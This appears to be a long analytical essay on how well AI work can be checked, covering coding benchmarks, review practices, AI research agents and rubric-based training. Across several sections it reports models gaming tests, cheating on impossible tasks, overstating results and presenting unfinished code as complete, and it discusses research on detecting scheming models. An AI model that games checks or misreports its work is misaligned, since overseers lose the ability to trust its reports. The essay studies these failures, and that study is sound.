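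Three experts had checked every problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and the industry relied on it for 18 months. A strict check can therefore have hidden flaws of its own, and a precise score may discourage people from looking for them. OpenAI investigated after progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The engineers could then compare each test with its description and identify exactly what was wrong.

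### Testing for what a maintainer would want

A developer can respond to these problems by making the check cover more. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects spent over 40 hours on each task and listed what they would require before merging a solution. Some requirements are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

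Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks limit which files a model may change, and an AI judge assesses style. The graders also run the model's own tests on the original, broken code. Those tests should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. To find weaknesses in the grading, each task's author tries to get a wrong solution accepted, then writes an unusual but correct one to see whether it is rejected.

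One task required a new function to handle every warning a program prints. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same message either way, but if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there. Running the current program can't expose this flaw, so the maintainers made it a blocker.

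When the benchmark launched in June, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), published the next day, gives Claude Fable 5's score as 29.3%.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a good programmer would infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

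| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores understate how often a model's work is good enough to merge, because a solution that passes every blocker can still lose marks for lesser faults. The new version also has larger tasks from a wider range of projects, so its lower scores don't measure thoroughness alone.

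Human programmers leave hidden flaws too. When Cognition audited solutions from real projects, it often found unusual cases that the original programmers had overlooked. In one project, an AI agent found a security hole in the published code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

A model's score can depend heavily on how strictly the benchmark defines success. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, which tracks how code quality declines as models keep working on a program, GPT-6 Astra solves 69% of the stages by the "core" measure and 16% by the "strict" one.

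### Cheating when there is no honest solution

A strict check gives a model a definite target for cheating. Anthropic measures this by giving models coding tasks that can't be solved honestly and counting how often they try to trick the tests instead of saying they can't solve the task. The article *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results from Anthropic's safety report on Opus 4.7. The second column of figures is for the same tasks with an added instruction not to cheat.

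| Model | Tried to cheat by default | Tried to cheat when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests about 40 attempts for each combination of model and instruction. If so, the true default rate for Opus 4.7 could be from about 30% to 60%, and the models' true default rates may not differ. But the fall from 45% to 12.5% is unlikely to be due to chance. Many users never write such an instruction, though, because they don't expect to need one.

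Telling a model not to cheat may not always help. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, also covers impossible tasks that involve operating a computer. Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3% of these tasks by default and 3.8% when told not to, while Opus 4.6 cheated on 24.0% by default and 31.6% when told not to.

These figures show that checkable tasks have an advantage, because a pass on an impossible one proves that something is wrong. An impossible task would be hard to set in copywriting, where someone could consider almost any fluent slogan for Gouda good. None of the figures shows how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

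Cheating is also harder to see in what a model writes about its code than in the code itself. A busy manager may read only the model's summary and accept it because it sounds competent, which applies a loose standard to a checkable task. Digital Applied reports that on Anthropic's test of such summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was dishonest in 65.2% of cases and Claude Fable 5 in 4.6%.

Other recent evidence is mostly favourable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. It also reports that the model tended to reason about how graders would mark its work, though this seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Neither report's summary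 gives a new rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks, so it isn't clear whether such cheating has declined.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strictest check. In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes each step in a form a computer can verify, and a small program rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before. A proof that passes is correct, even if it is unclear or ugly, and a model can't use confident prose to get a false step accepted.

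People still have to check whether the theorem is the one they wanted. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, since an empty list is never out of order. The proof would be valid even though the program is useless. The person should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Checking a short statement for such gaps is much easier than checking a hundred pages of argument, but it still takes judgement.

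In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in an ordinary written proof, but the proof checker Lean would reject the step that depended on it.

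Three out of 722 (0.4%) isn't the error rate, because nobody could have read all the papers in a day. The speed is better evidence. Once someone pointed out the sign error, there was nothing to argue about, whereas the dispute over the Commonwealth prize story went on with no agreed way to settle whether it was any good.

### Twice as much code, but no larger share of reverts

Most commercial software comes with tests but no proofs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. Output per developer roughly doubled within ten months of the order, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90% of code changes as written by AI.

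The researchers estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.8 times as many changes as without AI and 1.4 times as many reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one. Reverts therefore fell by about a fifth as a share of all changes, which suggests that the extra code was not much worse. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature.

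Meanwhile, people were reading less of the code.

| Share of code changes with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Humans approved about half of all changes without comment, both at the start and at the end. Reviewers had about twice as many changes to review as before, so they probably read many of them quickly, though a silent approval may still follow a careful reading.

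Less reading matters because programmers revert only the faults they notice:

share of changes reverted = share with a serious fault × chance that someone notices and reverts it

The share of changes that programmers revert can stay the same while serious faults become more common. If 4% of changes had a serious fault and programmers reverted half of those, they would revert 2% of all changes. They would also revert 2% if 6% of changes had a serious fault and they reverted only a third of those. But customers notice many faults that reviewers miss, because a page won't load or a payment fails, so the company is unlikely to have had a large increase in such faults without more reverts. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain could go unnoticed for much longer, and He and colleagues say their measures would miss them.

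*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in reviewers' comments across a larger set of code, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. Human reviewers made about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, even on changes with no sign of AI use. People still reviewed about 80% of those changes, but the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The count of comments doesn't show whether reviewers read less carefully or found less to criticise.

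### Has anyone compared the two kinds of work?

No study seems to have used the same method to measure hidden flaws in both strictly and loosely judged work. DELEGATE-52 doesn't allow this comparison because nearly all its tasks were checkable. Studies of sycophancy in mathematics use different questions and definitions of failure from studies of sycophancy in advice.

The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closest to testing this, because it included both reading questions and programs. Reviewers approved a smaller share of the wrong programs than of the wrong answers to reading questions, both before and after the models were trained on approval. This fits the idea that fewer flaws go unnoticed in checkable work. But the programming reviewers had relevant experience and more time for each output. The later criticisms of the experiment also apply. Even the reading questions had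 correct answers, so the experiment didn't test work such as slogans or paintings, which have none.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could plant known flaws in code, summaries and advertising copy, give reviewers the same time for each, and count how many flaws they missed. The flaws would have to be equally serious, and it isn't obvious what kind of misleading sentence in an advertisement is as bad as a bug that overcharges everyone who spends exactly $50.

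For now, the evidence that flaws in checkable work are easier to find later is stronger than the evidence that there are fewer of them. METR could give maintainers old code that had passed its tests and learn what the tests had missed. OpenAI could reread its benchmark after 18 months and find the faulty problems. Models can also cheat on strict checks, but a programmer who suspects cheating can write a new test and run the same code again. A client who suspects that last year's slogan was weak can ask for another opinion, but may have no way to find out whether a better slogan would have sold more.

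## Is judgement in research a more serious case than copywriting?

A mistaken research finding can do more damage than a weak advertising slogan, because other people build on it. A shop with a weak slogan may lose some sales, but it can try another next year. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers hope to hand much of this work to AI, with each generation of models helping to establish whether the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could convince careful people that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

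### How honest research could give a false all-clear

The research would lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal. Researchers can't safely test this by giving the model a chance to cause serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over to real use. That judgement is fuzzy and hard to supervise, because experts disagree and their mistakes may lean in the same direction.

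If developers train AI researchers on human approval of such judgements, the errors that survive will mostly be the kind reviewers miss, as in the example of the 1,000 drafts. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For instance, an AI agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model taking the test what it is for. Agents can also produce papers so quickly that reviewers feel pressed to hurry, and future arguments may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

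Human scientists make lasting mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance thought to carry light, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. That delay did little harm, but if a company releases a dangerous model because its assessment was wrong, the harm may come before anyone finds the error. This is the best reason to take research judgement more seriously than copywriting, though it applies mainly to safety research and other work where the first serious mistake may be irreversible.

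Much of the argument concerns systems that don't exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues say that AI research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research, but they have no measurements of either. As an early sign, they cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. They accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

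### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is competent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models behave, each with some evidence that a new model isn't scheming.

Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is dangerous. Each of the ten papers then reports a reassuring result, which a safe model is twice as likely to produce as a dangerous one. If the results are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1, and the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%.

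Now suppose all ten papers rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the tests can't tell the two kinds of model apart, and a dangerous model gets reassuring results as often as a safe one. Compared with a safe model, the likelihood that a dangerous one would produce all ten results is

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

The chance that the model is dangerous is then 0.101/1.101, or about 9%, roughly 90 times the first estimate. The table gives some variations. Except in the first row, every assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong.

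| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Ten papers, with no doubt about their assumptions | 0.1% |
| Ten papers, each with its own assumption | 0.25% |
| Ten papers with one shared assumption | 9.2% |
| Twenty papers with that same assumption | 9.1% |
| Twenty papers, ten on each of two unrelated assumptions | 1.0% |

Another ten papers of the same kind barely reduce the risk, while ten with a different assumption cut it to about a ninth. A close reader might find nothing wrong with any of the papers, because the company makes the mistake when it combines them.

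Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model also share their training, which gives them more reasons to make the same mistakes. Some of these shared influences are easy to spot, such as a technique used in two papers, but others may be unknown. The company could simplify its assessment by relying on a few key papers, but if an AI agent chose them, the company would have to trust the agent's choice.

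Readers who know that AI research contains errors will give it less weight and stay closer to their earlier beliefs. The main harm may then be a lot of wasted research, with little false confidence, but only if readers know how much to discount. If the company counted its ten papers as five, it would put the danger at 3%, still only a third of the correct figure. If it counted them as three, it would get 11%, which is about right here but far too cautious for ten papers with separate assumptions.

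### Is writing easy to supervise?

Bowkis and colleagues class ordinary writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise. They attribute models' skill at writing to reliable human feedback, since people can recognise good prose without being able to define it. If they are right, research judgement deserves more attention than work judged by taste.

Ryan Greenblatt's account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) seems to conflict with this. He finds that models barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, and he names conceptual and writing tasks as the clearest cases. The models' answers often strike him as bluffing.

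The two accounts are probably about different kinds of writing. A reader can tell whether a product description is lively, but an essay on how to manage a new technology is only as good as its reasoning, which may be very hard to judge. Most real writing has some of both. The shop's owner could judge the style of the Gouda description, but he couldn't tell from the style that the cheese consumption figure was false. Supervising a piece of writing is therefore about as hard as supervising its content.

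Even style may not be entirely easy to judge. In the study of five-sentence stories, experts and lay readers had opposite preferences, so a model trained on the experts' feedback would write differently from one trained on the lay readers'. Without an independent standard for a good story, nobody can show that either group's judgement was systematically flawed.

### Work that looks finished

Most of Greenblatt's account is about technical work. He once asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several tasks at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

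Greenblatt saw this pattern repeatedly. Models skipped the harder parts of a job, blamed time limits that didn't exist, and presented the result as complete. In one case, several agents worked on the same problem in parallel, and one cheated to get a much better score. Another model was asked to combine their approaches and described them all without clearly pointing out the cheating, though it recognised the cheating at once when asked. Greenblatt lost time refining the combined version.

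He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for appearing to succeed. This fits the theory of training on approval, but he presents it as a guess, and in several cases he couldn't tell dishonesty from lack of ability. His evidence is mainly his own experience of leaving Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to work alone on long, difficult projects. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this. An account like his can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

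### Experts disagree about research too

Human research doesn't have a firm standard of acceptance either. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

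Research proposals are no easier to judge. For its TASTE benchmark, Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare ideas for experiments. At first, they agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident ratings raised this to 68%. The finished benchmark has 92 comparisons, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the people who set the answers could discuss them and it couldn't. The answers are also preferences, and nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were worthwhile.

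### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues had AI-written papers graded by people who had already spent months on the same questions, rather than by ordinary peer reviewers. They took two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

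The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. They had also read the literature, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't exist, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

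AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses during the work. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

At least the original authors could see these flaws. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. This is some evidence against the idea that hard-to-check work always leads models to oversell. It doesn't show what a hurried reviewer who knew less about the question would have missed.

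The papers were also badly written. One reviewer called the paper he reviewed "dense and heavily hedged", even though the researchers had already asked the agents for more readable versions. Both reviewers noticed the problem, which supports the view that people can supervise writing easily. But the poor writing counts against the idea that easy supervision is enough to produce good writing.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches, and the core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the result probably doesn't depend on one model, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on the second question. It used up its money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

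### Inventing a method and choosing experiments

Epoch AI set a task with a more definite measure of success, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Models had to invent a training technique that would match the gains from one in a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's human-devised technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

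The comparison is demanding because the human method had worked well enough to publish. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to find anything as good. That doesn't excuse the exaggeration in the write-ups. Epoch could detect it because the gain was measurable, but someone who had asked for a new theory might have had only the model's own account to rely on.

Models do much better when the problem is fixed and each attempt gets a quick, reliable score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks. The model proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. The researchers recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

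Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay.

Jaffe and Sherburn also made four of the tasks harder to check by hiding the scoring method and the scores. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never tried the harder versions. Still, this comparison is cleaner than one between TasteVal and the two rejected papers, because only the feedback changed while the models and the underlying problems stayed the same.

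Claude Fable 5.1 was weak at interpreting results even when scores were available. The strongest human researchers first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress.

The models mostly combined and adjusted published methods. None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a truly invented component, but neither did any of the human ones. Prime Intellect, a company that separately tested newer models on AI research, also found no fundamentally new method in any run.

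### Have newer models stopped overselling?

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work.

The evidence since then is mixed. On Anthropic's test of how honestly models summarise their own coding work, Claude Fable 5 did far better than Sonnet 4.6. An auditor found no reward hacking in the final TasteVal submissions of four recent models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though Jaffe and Sherburn had designed the tasks and instructions to discourage it.

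The inflated write-ups in Epoch's test are evidence for the other side. OpenAI acknowledges in its own safety report that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheats, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Fable 5 was the best of three models at both the task and gaming its rules. The Opus 4.8 agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied stopped early, much as Greenblatt had described. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

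A large reduction by April 2027 still seems possible, but near-disappearance looks less likely. Greenblatt's forecast is hard to score because it concerns tasks near the limit of what models can do, and that limit keeps moving. A model can improve greatly on last year's tasks and still oversell its work on harder new ones.

### Can researchers work around weak judgement?

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that researchers need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They don't have to make a vastly superhuman system safe themselves. Because alignment research is their own field, they should be able to read and understand the model's work.

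If models have poor taste in research, Leike suggests letting them try many things, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments several times. He says decisions based on taste take up only a very small part of his team's research time. He also admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although it aimed much of its work on *scalable oversight* at them. Scalable oversight methods let people judge AI work they couldn't reliably judge unaided.

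TasteVal supports part of this, since models that can try things and see a score are now very effective. But someone still has to decide which findings to keep. Repeating experiments catches results due to chance, but not errors that come from a shared assumption. If the company repeated the experiments in all ten of its reassuring papers, it would get the same reassuring results. A decision that takes little time can also still be important. The agents that wrote the rejected papers ran experiments for days without much difficulty, but went wrong in a few choices they made in the first ten hours.

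Some work may also look impossible to check only because current models do it so badly. When every attempt is hopeless, a detailed scoring scheme can't separate them. Once some attempts are partly right, people can list what a good one needs and measure how close each comes. An accept-or-reject verdict doesn't show this progress, because the next model's paper might be much better and still be rejected.

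Models' research judgement seems to be improving steadily. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of planned experiments, the best closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction possible. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

However, those predictions could be compared with a true score. Better models will make more work checkable where people can recognise a good answer. But where human judgement is systematically flawed, better attempts may only be harder to fault, as the attractive picture of the bathroom was harder to fault than an empty file.

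## How can quality be measured without an answer key?

Most work without an answer key still contains things that someone can check. Suppose a cheese shop in Wisconsin asks a chatbot for an advertisement of no more than 40 words that mentions free postage and makes no health claims. It gets this:

> We age our Gouda in the cellar for 18 months, and it tastes of butterscotch and bonfire smoke. It's Wisconsin's first choice of cheese. Orders of $50 or more ship free.

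| Part of the advertisement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Length (30 words) | Count with a program |
| Free postage from $50 | Compare with the shop's terms |
| 18 months in the cellar | Ask the cheesemaker |
| "The cheese Wisconsin reaches for first" | Look for sales figures for the state |
| No health claims | Read it with that one question in mind |
| "Butterscotch and bonfire" | Taste the cheese, which settles it up to a point |
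| Charm | Ask people |

The claim about Wisconsin is the risky one. It sounds like a flourish, so a reader who judges the whole advertisement by taste will probably let it through. Checking each factual claim forces the reader to ask where the Wisconsin claim came from.

Comparing texts that are both correct also gives a cleaner measure of taste. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of texts, including promotional copy, with both texts grammatical, accurate and about the same length. Professional evaluators scored them only for creativity, style and emotional resonance. However, the set leaves out the closest calls because it keeps only pairs with a clear winner.

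Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's judgement is left after the checking. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of real choices, such as which press releases news outlets picked up and which stories readers voted for. They then tried to predict the choices with program-run checks, with written criteria added for an AI judge to apply, and with a full model that also learned directly from the texts. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always ranking the chosen text above the rejected one. The share of predictable preference that written criteria and checks capture is

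share = (score with written criteria and checks − 0.5) / (score of the full model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories on Reddit, the two scores were 0.665 and 0.792, so the share was 57%. The share was at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and lowest in creative writing and academic peer review. Some of the remainder comes from signals unrelated to quality rather than from taste. When the researchers adjusted for these signals, the full model's score on the stories fell towards 0.73, which would raise the share to about 72%.

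The written criteria did as well as the full model for best-of lists chosen by editors, so the shop may find it easier to write down what a good editor wants than what a crowd will like.

An advertisement can pass every separate check and still be dull, or mislead by what it leaves out. The chatbot's use of "butterscotch" in every advertisement shows up only when someone counts the word across many outputs.

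### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric turns a list like the shop's into a score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7–20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. Each criterion was essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). In the simplest version, an AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward for training is

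reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For the Gouda advertisement, the shop might compare a lively draft that keeps the false claim about Wisconsin with a plain but accurate one.

| Criterion | Weight | Lively draft | Plain draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factual claims are accurate | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| States the postage offer | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| No more than 40 words | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
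| Describes the flavour | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Names the shop | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to order | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 75% | 67.5% |

The false advertisement wins, even though accuracy has the highest weight, because its scores on three lower-weighted criteria make up for its inaccuracy. The shop can at least see why it won, which it couldn't do from a single score of 8 out of 10.

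Rubrics improved training in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. On a test of medical conversations, a model trained on an AI judge's overall impression scored 23.9%, while one trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9%. Training with rubrics written without those answers still gave a score of 32.0%, which is encouraging for advertising, where no reference answer exists. The test used rubrics, which may have favoured this kind of training, but the rubric-trained models also did better on multiple-choice science questions.

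The best results came when the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single overall score, so a rubric may be more useful for guiding judgement than for adding up scores on separate items.

### When a higher score means worse work

Models can also learn to satisfy a rubric without improving the work. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with a fairly reliable AI judge, then used three stronger models to compare its answers with those from before training. The stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original answers on 78.4% when they weren't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

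About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The shop would ask for the flavour and the postage offer, but it probably wouldn't think to write "does not suggest that Gouda is the state's favourite cheese".

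A less reliable judge makes the problem worse. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the cheaper of two training judges increasingly gave credit for criteria the answers hadn't met. Early in training on medical tasks, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria this judge had newly credited, rising to 65% later. With the better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

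*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the gap between rubric scores and answer quality to adding up points. After the researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on doctors' separate criteria for whether the answer made the right decision for the patient. Told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

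The researchers then grouped the criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, and added conditions that would void a group. The score on the doctors' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, but stayed well below the untrained model's because an answer can still gain points in one group to make up for failing another. For the shop, the equivalent would be to give no marks to an advertisement with a false claim, much as FrontierCode does with its blockers.

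Another remedy is to keep changing the rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Dropout*. When they trained a medical model in the usual way, the score from the judge used in training rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. When they left out a random half of the criteria at each step, the stronger judge's score averaged 30.1% late in training, compared with 28.2% with the usual method. In science, the average was 57.4% compared with 50.4%, but the score still fell from its peak.

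A rising total score can also hide a fall in one of its parts. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found this in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* when they tracked the parts separately, which anyone who uses a rubric can do with almost no extra work.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the measure that fell in medicine, science and dialogue rose by 16 points in writing. Two AI judges that didn't see the rubric also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing was an exception. The result counts against the idea that rubrics fail most where standards are loosest, but no people rated the writing, and the AI judges may both favour the style that training produced.

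*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a rubric fixes the criteria in advance, while good creative work may succeed in ways nobody expected. Its researchers tried an elaborate tree of criteria for creative work and abandoned it. The shop's rubric has no line for "bonfire", and a writer who aimed only for the listed criteria might never have thought of it.

### Comparing drafts and reading disagreement

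People often find it easier to choose between two drafts than to score either one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write each piece of work to an excellent, good or intermediate standard, so they knew which was meant to be better. When the lawyers compared two pieces directly, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. With rubrics written by legal experts, that piece scored higher 54.2% of the time. A comparison took about two minutes, while scoring with a rubric took nearly five.

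The better pieces were usually longer, though. When the researchers reversed which piece was longer in some pairs, they estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that held for all the comparisons, the remaining advantage would put direct choice at about 56%, close to the rubrics. The link with length isn't necessarily bias, because longer legal work may be more thorough.

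Comparing two drafts can't reveal a flaw they share. If two advertisements both say Gouda is Wisconsin's favourite cheese, a panel can pick the better one without anyone questioning the claim.

Panels also disagree, sometimes because their members have different tastes. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 creative professionals judged AI-made advertising images, web pages, videos and other designs. They agreed more on whether the work followed the brief than on whether it looked good. One thought an advertising image was "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. Both could be right. Neither thought the image was mediocre, but a client who averaged their scores would conclude that it was.

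On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, evaluators' agreement on the advertising images rose from 0.35 for first ideas to 0.55 for final corrections, when they talked much more about typography. On web pages it fell from 0.48 to 0.33, because by the end all the pages worked and only preference separated them. Each kind of work had only about five evaluators, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Some disagreement comes from a poor brief. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed nearly 61,000 doctors' judgements of AI answers. The doctors split in 22.5% of cases, but differences in their strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the patient's question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain.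 Most of the disagreement remained unexplained, but a client can at least supply missing information. If one member of the panel thinks the Gouda advertisement is for chefs and another thinks it is for tourists, the shop should tell them who it is for and ask again.

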